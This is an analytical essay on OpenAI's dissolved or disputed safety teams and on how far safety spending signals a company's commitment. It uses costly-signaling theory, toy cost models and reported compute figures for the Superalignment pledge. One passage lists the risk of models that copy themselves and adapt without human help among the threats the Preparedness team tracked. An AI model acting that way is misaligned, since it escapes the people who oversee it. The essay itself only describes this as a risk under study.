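# Dissolved AI safety teams and what they reveal about the original investment

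## Safety teams as evidence of a company's intentions

An AI safety team is a group of staff inside an AI company who study how the company's systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The work ranges from testing a model before its release to research on systems that nobody has built yet. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has announced several such teams since 2023 and has ended at least three: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in early 2026. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that a fourth team, Preparedness, had gone the same way, which OpenAI denies. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of tasks.)

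People outside a company tend to see a new AI safety team as a sign that the company's managers worry about the dangers of AI, and the team's closure as a sign that they don't. They give these events a lot of weight because they have little other evidence of what the managers intend.

### Why outsiders look at the spending

How seriously a company takes a risk depends on what its managers do when safety work gets in the way of a product. Outsiders almost never see this, because they aren't in the meetings where people argue for delaying a launch and they can't rerun the internal tests. In a June 2024 open letter quoted in NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*, a group of current and former OpenAI employees complained that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their technology can do, how far their safety measures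 go and how large the risks are. At the time, the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

Rival companies also have trouble judging each other's intentions. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team until its end, describes people who assume that others will cut corners on safety because they "can't tell what the ground truth is", or because they expect the others to change their minds later. The first worry is that a company is hiding carelessness now, and the second is that a careful company will become careless. A safety team is some evidence that a company is careful now, but much weaker evidence of what it will do in two years.

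A company's statement that it cares about safety is cheap talk. The company can say it just as easily whether or not it means it, so the statement should do little to persuade a listener. A costly signal is an action that shows intent because a company without that intent would find it too expensive to take. Expense alone doesn't make an action a signal, because the action must also be a worse bargain for a company that is pretending than for one that is sincere.

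Suppose Ann and Bob each tell their friends that they are taking up the piano. Ann wants to play, while Bob wants his friends to think of him as someone who plays. The friends can't tell which of them wants to play from the announcement, since both would make it. Lessons are every Saturday morning. Ann and Bob give up the same amount of time, but Ann gets the playing as well as the reputation, while Bob gets only the reputation. Bob will probably go for a few weeks. Someone who is still giving up Saturdays after two years probably wants to play, as Ann does.

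The same comparison works for companies. Take a committed company, which values the safety work itself, and an uncommitted company, which wants only the reputation for it. Let C be the cost of a safety investment, R the worth of the reputation it brings (with recruits, customers and regulators, say), and V the value that the committed company puts on the work. The uncommitted company invests if R is larger than C. The committed company invests if R + V is larger than C. The investment therefore tells them apart only when

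R < C < R + V.

Suppose a safety project earns any company a reputation worth 10, and a committed company also values the work itself at 15. Both a committed company and an indifferent one will take on a project that costs 5, so an outsider who sees the project can't tell which kind of company it is. Only the committed company will take on a project that costs 20. Neither will take on one that costs 30, so the absence of a very expensive project doesn't prove indifference.

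In real companies, founders, researchers and finance staff want different things, and outsiders can't look up R or V. But they can still use the inequality to ask, about any announced investment, whether a company that wanted only a good reputation would have spent that much.

### Compute, and what a share of it costs

Compute is usually the resource whose sacrifice reveals most about an AI developer's intentions. It is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, used to train, run and study AI models. The developer needs it to build its next model, serve customers of its current one and run nearly every experiment its researchers think of. These uses compete, because a chip running a safety experiment can't train the next product at the same time.

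Salaries for a team of this size are a much smaller commitment than a fifth of OpenAI's chips. The company expected about $3.7 billion in revenue in 2024, according to NBC DFW. Twenty-five researchers at an assumed $1 million each would cost $25 million, well under one percent of that.

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, the company put the cut-off at June 2023, so chips it bought afterwards did not count. The amount was still large, because "secured" covered everything OpenAI had access to plus everything it had on order, according to Jan Leike, who led the new team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

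Leike gave that explanation in a podcast interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). The interviewer, Daniel Filan, also asked why the figure was 20% and not 5% or 80%. Leike said he wanted a number "large enough so that it's clear that we are serious". He said a much larger one would have made people doubt that OpenAI could do it, because the company also needed a lot of compute to develop frontier models, the most capable models of their day. This is close to the inequality above, which requires a pledge large enough to rule out an insincere company but small enough for a sincere one to carry out. Leike thought the pledge was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend).

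The pledge also had a practical purpose beyond signaling. Leike's team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person and then run it at enormous scale. That plan needs chips whether or not anybody is watching, and for a committed company this is what V consists of. The company makes the sacrifice only when it hands over the promised compute, and Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything near the promised amount.

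Some spending under the name of safety involves no sacrifice. Leike told Filan that the alignment method reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, had made models much more valuable commercially, which gave AI companies a reason to pay for research of that kind. By mid-2023, probably more than a hundred people across many OpenAI teams, and perhaps hundreds by Leike's estimate, were working on aligning the company's current models. Superalignment had about 20. A company with no commitment to safety would still pay for the larger group, because customers like a chatbot that follows instructions. The 20 people working on what Leike called "a problem that we don't have yet" are better evidence of commitment, even though Leike hoped that their methods would also help with the next model.

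### OpenAI's four teams

Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor and the first head of Preparedness, introduced the team in the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023) with a joke: "In academia, you start a committee; in industry, you start a team." He then distinguished it from the company's other safety teams. Safety Systems dealt with people who abuse OpenAI's existing products, and Superalignment dealt with AI systems that might themselves act against people. Preparedness was to track what malicious people could do with AI as it improved. IBJ's *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI* describes roughly the same division in terms of time, with Safety Systems working on present problems such as racist bias, Superalignment on an imagined future in which AI has outstripped human intelligence, and Preparedness on the period in between.

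In practice, Preparedness had to measure whether a model could give somebody more help with hacking a computer or building a biological weapon than that person could find online. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI also assigned the team the risks of personalised persuasion and of models that copy themselves and adapt without human help.

Superalignment did longer-range research. OpenAI's methods for controlling its models relied on people judging the models' output, and the company expected those methods to fail once the models were much smarter than those people. The team had four years to find better methods.

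AGI Readiness advised OpenAI's executives and board on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for increasingly capable AI. Brundage credits this team and its predecessor, Policy Research, with starting the company's programme of external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults. The two teams also drove work on the first several system cards, the documents on risks and testing that OpenAI publishes with its models.

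Mission Alignment fits the label "safety team" least well. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company created it to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* quotes OpenAI's description of the team as "a support function" for helping employees and the public understand that mission. Few people would have taken seven staff with that job as strong evidence of OpenAI's caution, so their reassignment can't weaken that evidence much.

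The end dates of these teams are less exact than a table suggests. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported on 17 May 2024 that OpenAI had "effectively dissolved" Superalignment, but the company told reporters that the change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The end of AGI Readiness is usually dated to Brundage's public announcement, which *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) places on 23 October 2024. Preparedness may not have ended at all. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the team closed at the end of July 2026, but OpenAI denied this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026).

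| Team | Purpose | Start | Reported end | Size | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people | 5 July 2023 | 17 May 2024 | About 20 at the start, about 25 at the end | OpenAI, Filan, Kahn, Bloomberg Law |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world could handle increasingly capable AI | Not known | 23 October 2024 | Not known | Brundage, Meyer |
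| Mission Alignment | Promoting and explaining the company's mission | 25 September 2024 | February 2026 | Six or seven | Platformer, Data Phoenix |
| Preparedness | Measuring, forecasting and guarding against catastrophic risks from models | Autumn 2023 | Disputed: end of July 2026 according to the Financial Times, still in existence according to OpenAI | Not known | OpenAI, Constantin, Engadget |

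"End" in the table means dissolution, when the team stops existing as a unit with its own leader and budget, whether or not its members and tasks remain at the company. A change of leader alone doesn't count. For example, OpenAI moved Madry to other work in July 2024, as NBC DFW reported, and Preparedness continued without him.

### Team, resources and authority

A company can separately take away a safety team, its resources, and its authority over releases, but a headline about a disbanded team does not distinguish between the three.

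A team is a unit on the organisation chart, so a company can abolish it and keep all its people and projects. When OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended, its economists went to work under the company's new chief economist, the other members joined various teams, and Brundage arranged to pass some projects to Mission Alignment, which was just starting.

A team's resources (staff time, money and compute) can shrink while it keeps its name and leader. According to Kahn, OpenAI reassesses its internal compute budget every quarter, so a team's share could fall several times in a year without any announcement. Resources can also remain after a team is dissolved. OpenAI had pledged its 20% to the problem of aligning superintelligence and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so under that pledge the compute could have continued after Superalignment was dissolved.

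A safety team may never have had authority, meaning the power to delay or stop a release. Superalignment did research and AGI Readiness gave advice. Madry's team, Preparedness, came closer because it was drafting rules for when OpenAI should halt a model's deployment or even its development. But by Madry's account, the team supplied measurements and sent monthly reports to the company's leadership and to a separate safety advisory group. That group made recommendations, and its members came from across the company, including the product side. One listener at the talk objected that a panel of OpenAI employees was a biased judge of OpenAI's models. Madry replied that the panel existed to guide internal decisions and that the company also sought outside views. In 2024, OpenAI also set up a Safety and Security Committee and then turned it into an independent oversight committee of the board.

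So if Preparedness did end, that did not necessarily change who can stop a launch. A company could also keep a well-staffed team while its managers quietly stop acting on the team's findings. That would probably matter more for safety than a dissolution, and outsiders would be far less likely to hear about it. The team is the easiest of the three to see from outside, which is a good reason not to assume that the other two ended with it.

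There are several possible explanations when a company dissolves a safety team that it once presented as proof of its seriousness. The company may never have been committed to the work and may have funded the team for the sake of its reputation. Or it may have been committed at first, but its intentions later changed or the people who held them lost influence. The simple model of committed and uncommitted companies can't account for this second possibility, because it treats a company's type as fixed. It may also be that nobody's intentions changed and the work only moved to another part of the company.

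## Why spending that can be stopped is weaker evidence

The inequality R < C < R + V only separates a committed company from an uncommitted one if the company that invests actually pays C. When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, nearly all of the cost was still to come. The spending on salaries and chips would be spread over the following four years, and OpenAI's managers could change their minds in any of those years. An uncommitted company in that position weighs the reputation it gains against only what it has to spend before it can stop without embarrassment, rather than against the full cost of the promise.

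Most of the theory about this comes from the study of international relations. Governments also have reasons to bluff, and they want to know whether other governments mean what they say.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for a government to make a threat or a promise believable. It can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. That money is gone whatever the government does next. Or it can tie its hands by committing itself in public. It loses nothing if it keeps its word, but if it backs down, its own citizens will think less of it, a loss Fearon calls an audience cost.

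A sunk cost is evidence about what the government already wants, because a government that cared little about the dispute wouldn't have spent the money. But it doesn't give the government a new reason to follow through, as tied hands do by making backing down worse for it.

In Fearon's game model, leaders never bluff with either method, meaning they don't pay or create these costs and then fail to respond when another state challenges them. Fearon left open why this logic seems to fail in some real crises. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing becomes possible in a model where mobilisation combines the two methods, since the state has to pay for it in any case and it also improves the state's chances in a war. So Fearon's result doesn't hold for every signal that mixes the two, and most real signals mix them.

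Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that sunk costs and tied hands differ both in when the cost arrives and in whether it depends on later behavior. A government incurs a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later. When it ties its hands, it incurs an audience cost later, and only if it breaks its word. Treating these two differences separately gives four combinations, two of which the earlier literature had named.

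| | Same cost whether or not the sender keeps its word | Cost depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays at once | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Sender pays later | Installment costs | Tied hands |

Suppose Ann wants her friends to believe that she is serious about the piano. She could buy a piano that she can't resell (a sunk cost), promise to play at a friend's wedding in June and look foolish if she can't (tying hands), pay a deposit that the music school returns to pupils who finish the year (a reducible cost), or sign up for a lesson every Saturday (an installment cost). The lessons are the easiest for Bob, who isn't serious, to copy, because he can stop going.

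Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost. The upkeep is substantial. Quek cites a total of $384 million for the special infrastructure at existing airbases, and estimates that a single base then costs about $260 million a year to run. Quek also points out that the building costs are sunk only once the government builds the base, not when it announces it.

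Installment costs can be irrevocable or stoppable. They are irrevocable when the sender can't get out of them, for instance because dismantling the base would cost more than keeping it going. An ally can then count on the payments, although it may care less about distant ones. Installment costs are stoppable when the sender might not pay them all. When it announces the spending, the sender wants everyone to expect the full series of payments, but a year later it may prefer not to make them. Quek calls this a commitment problem. If the problem is small, the signal may still convince people by itself. If it is severe, the sender needs something else to hold it to the payments, most obviously tied hands, which penalize it for stopping.

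### Where a safety team belongs

A company can later stop most of its spending on a safety team. Some of the investment, such as managers' time and recruiting effort, is sunk from the start, but nearly all of it is salaries and compute that the company pays for as it goes along.

A safety team is also much easier to abandon than a nuclear base. Quek notes that even leaving a base is expensive, because someone has to dismantle it and bring the weapons home. A company that closes a safety team avoids that expense and gets back chips and researchers it badly wants for other work, so managers are tempted to close the team every time they discuss the budget.

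OpenAI's compute pledge was also an installment cost that the company could stop paying, though its specific terms tied the company's hands somewhat. Journalists can check terms like "20%" and "four years", and critics can cite them against the company, which isn't true of a statement that safety matters. But such terms only constrain a company if people find out that it has broken its pledge and then penalize it. OpenAI gave a total and a period but no amount for any particular quarter, so a low allocation in the first year didn't clearly break the promise.

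Safety spending is a reducible cost only if the company has to keep its promise to recover the money. Safety work that is profitable regardless is easy to confuse with this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, pays for itself whether or not the company ever keeps a promise about more dangerous systems.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner. (Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.) They give examples for both governments and companies:

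- Public commitments to test and evaluate AI models tie hands.
- Large investments in testing facilities, and licensing requirements for algorithms, are sunk costs.
- Sustained verification of AI systems, and tools that account for how data centres use their chips, are installment costs.
- Investments in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, are reducible costs.

Their general definition fits tied hands better than the other types of signal. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down, but a company that has built a testing facility has paid for it whether or not it backs down. Readers also need Quek's further distinction to judge how convincing the installment examples are, because a company that verifies its systems this year can stop next year unless something prevents it.

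Imbrie, Daniels and Toner give the example of Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. They class the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up revenue that it couldn't get back later. Anthropic could have ended the delay at any time, but by the time outsiders learned of it, the company had already waited, so nobody had to guess whether it would. An installment that outsiders have seen a company pay is as good evidence as a sunk cost, and only future installments are in doubt.

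CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also cautions that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments. An elected leader can lose office for breaking a public promise. It is less obvious who would punish the managers of an AI company for closing a research team.

### What imitation costs

A small model shows how much it matters that a company can stop spending. The model uses invented numbers and counts a payment in four years the same as a payment today.

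A safety team costs 10 a quarter. Announcing the team immediately earns the company a reputation worth 60. A committed company also values the team's work at 12 a quarter, while an uncommitted company places no value on it.

A binding promise to fund the team for four years, or 16 quarters, costs 160. The committed company gets 60 for its reputation and 16 × 12 = 192 for the work, a net gain of 92. The uncommitted company gets only the 60 for its reputation and would lose 100, so it doesn't make the promise. Anyone who sees a company make this promise can therefore conclude that the company is committed.

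Now suppose the company can close the team after three quarters without looking ridiculous (Superalignment lasted a little over ten months), but loses 40 in bad press and departing staff if outsiders notice. If the chance that they notice is 50%, an uncommitted company spends 30 on the team and loses an average of 20 from exposure. The total of 50 is less than the 60 that the reputation is worth, so the company gains by imitating a committed one. If the chance is 90%, the total is 30 + 36 = 66, and the company loses by imitating. With these numbers, imitation is profitable only when the chance of being noticed is below 75%.

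The uncommitted company could also keep the team but secretly give it a tenth of the resources. Three quarters would then cost 3 instead of 30. With a 50% chance of exposure and the same penalty, the expected total is 23, well below the 60 that the company gains. Even if exposure were certain, the total would be 43, and imitation would still be profitable.

More generally, let n be the number of quarters for which the company keeps the team, f the share of the announced funding that it really provides, and p the chance that outsiders catch it. An uncommitted company imitates if

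10nf + 40p < 60.

| What the uncommitted company does | Spending on the team | Average penalty | Total cost | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a binding four-year promise | 160 | 0 | 160 | −100 |
| Stops after 3 quarters, 50% chance of exposure | 30 | 20 | 50 | +10 |
| Stops after 3 quarters, 90% chance of exposure | 30 | 36 | 66 | −6 |
| Funds a tenth for 3 quarters and stops, 50% chance | 3 | 20 | 23 | +37 |
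| Funds a tenth for 3 quarters and stops, 90% chance | 3 | 36 | 39 | +21 |
| Funds a tenth for all 16 quarters, 50% chance | 16 | 20 | 36 | +24 |

The last row is the most awkward for outsiders, because a company can keep an underfunded team for all four years and still come out ahead. A team's survival is therefore weak evidence if nobody outside can see its budget. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily somebody can send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. A team's name is very fakeable, unlike a fully funded team, which is why reports about how much compute Superalignment actually received matter so much.

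Outsiders who can check a safety team's funding learn more from seeing it continue than from the team's announcement. When imitation is cheap, both committed and uncommitted companies will announce a team. Another quarter of funding costs either company 10. The committed company gets work worth 12 in return, so it continues even if nobody is watching. The uncommitted company gains no new reputation, so it wants to stop funding the team as soon as it safely can. After six fully funded quarters, it would have spent everything the reputation was worth, even with no risk of exposure. If outsiders see a company pay for a seventh quarter, it is very probably committed, at least for now.

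The model assumes that outsiders give a reputation worth 60 to any company that announces a team. If they understood the incentives, they would give less. Suppose there are 100 companies, 50 of them committed, and the reputation shrinks in proportion to the share of announcing companies that are only pretending. If imitation costs 50, uncommitted companies join in until the reputation has dropped to 50, which happens when ten of them have joined. An announcement is then still some evidence of commitment, since 50 of the 60 companies making one are sincere. If imitation costs 23, all 50 uncommitted companies join, because the reputation falls only to 30. Outsiders then learn nothing from an announcement, since every company makes one.

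Timing also matters, because the company receives its whole reputation on the first day. If outsiders gave it out gradually, at 3.75 a quarter over the four years, an uncommitted company would never pay 10 a quarter to earn it, but it would still pay 1 a quarter for an underfunded team. Giving out reputation gradually therefore helps against early stopping but not against secret underfunding.

In the model, binding itself costs the committed company nothing, because it was going to pay for all 16 quarters anyway. This fits Yoder's (2026) point in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender, but not necessarily to an honest one. But Yoder also argues that when states try to convince each other that they are harmless, the signals available to them are usually costly for honest states too. The same is probably true of AI companies. A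 sincere company may want to keep its options open in case the research plan fails or it needs the chips to keep up with its rivals. So outsiders can't conclude that a company is insincere just because it won't bind itself.

### When the full cost isn't enough

Even a binding promise sometimes fails to separate the two kinds of company. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) used Quek's four mechanisms to examine whether the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think sunk costs and installment costs would work badly, because an aggressive state would accept them too. It has even more to gain than a restrained state from being left alone until it is strong enough to attack.

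The piano-lesson reasoning fails in the same way for companies if an uncommitted company wants the reputation more than a sincere one does. Suppose the uncommitted company is planning reckless launches and a good reputation keeps regulators away from them. That reputation might then be worth 170 to it instead of 60, so it would pay the full 160. It is hard to say whether real companies are in this position, but a company with more to hide does have more reason to spend money on gaining trust.

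Patell and Guest also describe a "type shift" problem, which arises when new people take over the decisions or the old ones change their minds. This alone can make a signal fail, even if it would be credible from a sender with fixed aims. For example, the committed company might have new managers after three quarters who value the safety work at 8 a quarter instead of 12. Paying for the remaining 13 quarters would lose them 26, while stopping would cost them 20 on average if the chance of exposure is 50%, so they would stop. The company was sincere when it made the announcement, but outsiders who relied on it to expect four years of work were still wrong.

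Growing power can have a similar effect even if intentions stay the same. Yoder argues that a rising state's cooperative behaviour may be weak evidence of its intentions, because it may cooperate only while others can still punish it. A young AI company that needs recruits, investors and friendly regulators has strong reasons to keep a safety team. Some of those reasons may weaken as the company becomes rich, and a penalty of 40 that deterred it at first may later be too small to matter.

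### How people respond to costly signals

The discussion so far has been about what outsiders should conclude. But how much reputation a company can gain from a promise it may not keep depends on what they actually conclude.

Quek tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read that Country X and Country Z had a territorial dispute and that X was threatening war unless Z withdrew. Quek randomly assigned each person to one of the four mechanisms and to a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly). Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

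| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 | Rise from cost 0 to cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 |

The rows are hard to compare because the ratings differ by more than a point even when the signal costs nothing, evidently due to the wording of each mechanism. Comparisons within a row are safer. Reducible costs made the threat more believable at both price levels. For the other mechanisms, a cost of 2 did no better than a cost of 0. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender isn't willing to send a stronger one. For the same reason, a company that sets up a tiny safety team might get little credit for it.

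Installment costs had the smallest effect, and the evidence for any effect is thin. A cost of 10 scored half a point higher than a cost of 2, a gap that chance would produce about 4% of the time. It scored 0.35 points higher than a free signal, but chance would produce that gap about 15% of the time, so the difference may not be real. The abstract of the published version (2021) reports that each mechanism can improve credibility when the costs are high. For installment costs, that holds only when a high cost is compared with a low one, not with a free signal. Quek takes the weak result as a sign that people discount future costs.

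Installments that can be stopped might be even weaker signals, but Quek didn't test them. The instructions, in the supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, told participants that X "will pay" the total cost over time, so they had no reason to wonder whether X would stop halfway, which is the main uncertainty about a safety team. Quek lists the effect of such doubts as a question for later experiments.

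An earlier set of experiments gave a more discouraging result. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, found that players were more likely to sink costs when the experimenter had given them strong reasons to fight, as the theory predicts. But the receivers didn't back down as the senders expected. About half of them gave in to a threat that cost nothing, and a sunk cost did not make them more likely to give in. However, the sunk cost was only 2 on the ten-point scale, and a cost of 2 made no difference in the later experiment either. So the receivers may have been ignoring a small cost rather than costs in general.

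*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament and the public. Both sunk costs and tied hands made both groups more inclined to believe that a state was determined. The politicians' responses varied a good deal, and their general views on foreign policy explained the differences better than their military or political experience did. An AI company's audience is probably at least as divided, so the same safety team may impress a new recruit but not a long-standing critic.

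All of these experiments were about threats. A safety team is closer to a promise not to do harm, and people seem to be harder to convince of that. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on the American public, found that people took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as good evidence of hostility but didn't take the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Yoder suggests that reassurance is difficult partly because observers often can't tell which of a state's aims lies behind a cooperative act. An AI company's safety spending is ambiguous in the same way, since much of it also improves the product.

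## The view that the pledge was empty from the start

In *Links For July 2023*, the blogger Scott Alexander implicitly applied the inequality R < C < R + V to OpenAI. He described the compute pledge as "more resources than would be worth spending on a posture" and took it as strong evidence that the company cared about alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubted that the new team's research plan would work, but in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* he called the resources a "real and meaningful commitment".

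Less than three years later, Mowshowitz used the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake" in *OpenAI #16* (2026), his commentary on a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On this view, Alexander's reasoning was fine, but OpenAI never handed over the fifth of its chips that he was reasoning about. If OpenAI never meant to, the pledge was empty when the company made it, and the dissolution ten months later only drew attention to that.

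Superalignment is the best case for this view because OpenAI pledged a specific figure that it could later fall short of. The company gave no comparable figure for AGI Readiness or Mission Alignment.

### What the pledge left open

OpenAI had pledged a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" to superintelligence alignment, over four years. The pledge was less precise than it sounds. To check in May 2024 whether OpenAI was keeping it, someone would have needed to know which chips the company was counting, how much compute it should have provided by then, whose work qualified and who decided.

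The wording is fairly clear about the chips, since "to date" excludes anything OpenAI bought later, but many people missed this. The South China Morning Post ran the story under a headline about a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Jan Leike that summer for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said in his introduction that the project would get 20% of the company's computational resources. Leike explained what "secured" meant when Wiblin passed on a sceptical listener's question. Most people who read the headlines wouldn't have heard the explanation, so OpenAI probably got credit for a bigger promise than it had made.

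Even the team didn't know the schedule. One of Kahn's sources for his Fortune report said nobody had given the team clear metrics. The promise could have meant 20% of the compute in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or only 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth. To compare these schedules, let one unit be all the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, running for one year.

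| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5% each year | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The top row is the most natural reading, because chips can be used year after year, so a team given a fifth of them for four years has that fifth in each year. On the other two schedules, OpenAI owed only a fifth of one year's computing, spread over four years, which is a quarter as much.

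It was also unclear whose work counted. Leike told Wiblin within weeks of the announcement that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another team that was good at scaling things up might end up using a lot of it. So OpenAI didn't invent this point afterwards as an excuse, but it did later stretch it. In July 2024 a group of US senators asked, in a letter that Senator Schatz's office published, what OpenAI was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it didn't plan to, what the real percentage was. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to "AI safety" over "a multi-year period", and that it had always meant this for the whole company.

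"AI safety" covers far more than superintelligence alignment and could include the commercially useful work of making ChatGPT follow instructions. On that reading, the company might have kept its promise without giving Superalignment any chips.

OpenAI did not name a decision-maker. In practice, the decision fell to the executives who set the compute budget each quarter, and they also had to find chips for everything else the company wanted to do.

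### How growth shrank the pledge

As a company's total compute grows, a fixed amount becomes a smaller share of it. Suppose OpenAI uses one unit of compute in the first year and triples that every year. Over four years it uses 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units. The most generous schedule provides a fifth of the original stock in each of the four years. Delivered in full, that comes to 0.8 units, or 2% of the total. The two smaller schedules each come to 0.5%.

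OpenAI's compute did roughly triple each year. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), measured it in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* by the electrical power it draws: 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. These are year-end capacities, according to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Because newer chips also do more work with the same electricity, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. At that rate the company uses 85 units in four years, and the full pledge is less than 1% of that total.

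Friar's figures also give a rough idea of how much compute was promised. If the stock in the pledge was about 0.2 gigawatts, a fifth of it for four years is 0.16 gigawatt-years. Using all its capacity at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have supplied that in 31 days, or in about 18 days after allowing for better chips. The real stock may have been larger, because it included chips on order. Even if it was three times as large, supplying the full four-year amount would have taken about three months at the end-of-2025 capacity.

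In 2023 the same promise was expensive. Friar writes that revenue "directly tracks available compute", and OpenAI had $2 billion in annualized revenue on those 0.2 gigawatts. A fifth of the chips therefore corresponded to roughly $400 million a year, or $1.6 billion over four years. This is a crude average, since many of the chips were used for research and did not yet bring in revenue. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker put the pledged compute at potentially more than a billion dollars, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

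The share of its compute that OpenAI had to give up depended heavily on when it fulfilled the pledge. Handing over 0.2 units in the first year would take a fifth of the starting stock. In the fourth year, OpenAI could hand over all 0.8 units at once and lose 3% of that year's compute. A company that wanted to keep the letter of the promise while giving up the smallest share of its compute would wait until the fourth year.

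### What the team received

A half-dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its quarterly allocations never came close to the promised 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings, but the leadership routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. OODA Loop relayed a TechCrunch report in which a member of the team said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the 20%.

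Kahn's sources compared the team's compute with the right total, the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but his report doesn't give the team's share as a figure. A figure came in April 2026. According to the New Yorker passage quoted in Mowshowitz, four people who worked on the team or closely with it said that its actual resources were between 1% and 2% of "the company's compute". A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI's denial comes straight after this claim and seems to apply to it, not to the 1% to 2% figure.

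The reported 1% to 2% can't be compared directly with the 2% in the tripling example, so the resemblance doesn't show that the team got what OpenAI had promised. The 2% in the example is an average over four years, and the fourth year alone accounts for 27 of the 40 units. Superalignment existed only for the first ten months, when an even schedule would have given it a fifth of the mid-2023 stock. If OpenAI's compute had doubled by then, 2% of the new total would have been 4% of the old stock, which is a fifth of what the team should have had, before any allowance for bad chips.

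OpenAI looks better under the other schedules. A share of 4% isn't far short of 5% a year, and 1% or 2% in the first year fits the back-loaded schedule. The New Yorker's figure therefore doesn't prove by itself that OpenAI broke its word. The figure and the pledge are also shares of different totals, so a breach is less clear than it looks in the newsletter Tech Brew, which put the figure next to a pledge of "a fifth of its computing power".

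### What an unfunded promise costs

The case that the pledge was empty depends more on whether OpenAI ever planned to deliver than on the exact percentage. Friar writes that securing world-class compute "requires commitments made years in advance". A company that intended to put a fifth of its chips on one research problem would have had to decide roughly when, and to tell the people who would use them. Nobody told the Superalignment team the schedule. According to the New Yorker passage in Mowshowitz, when Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

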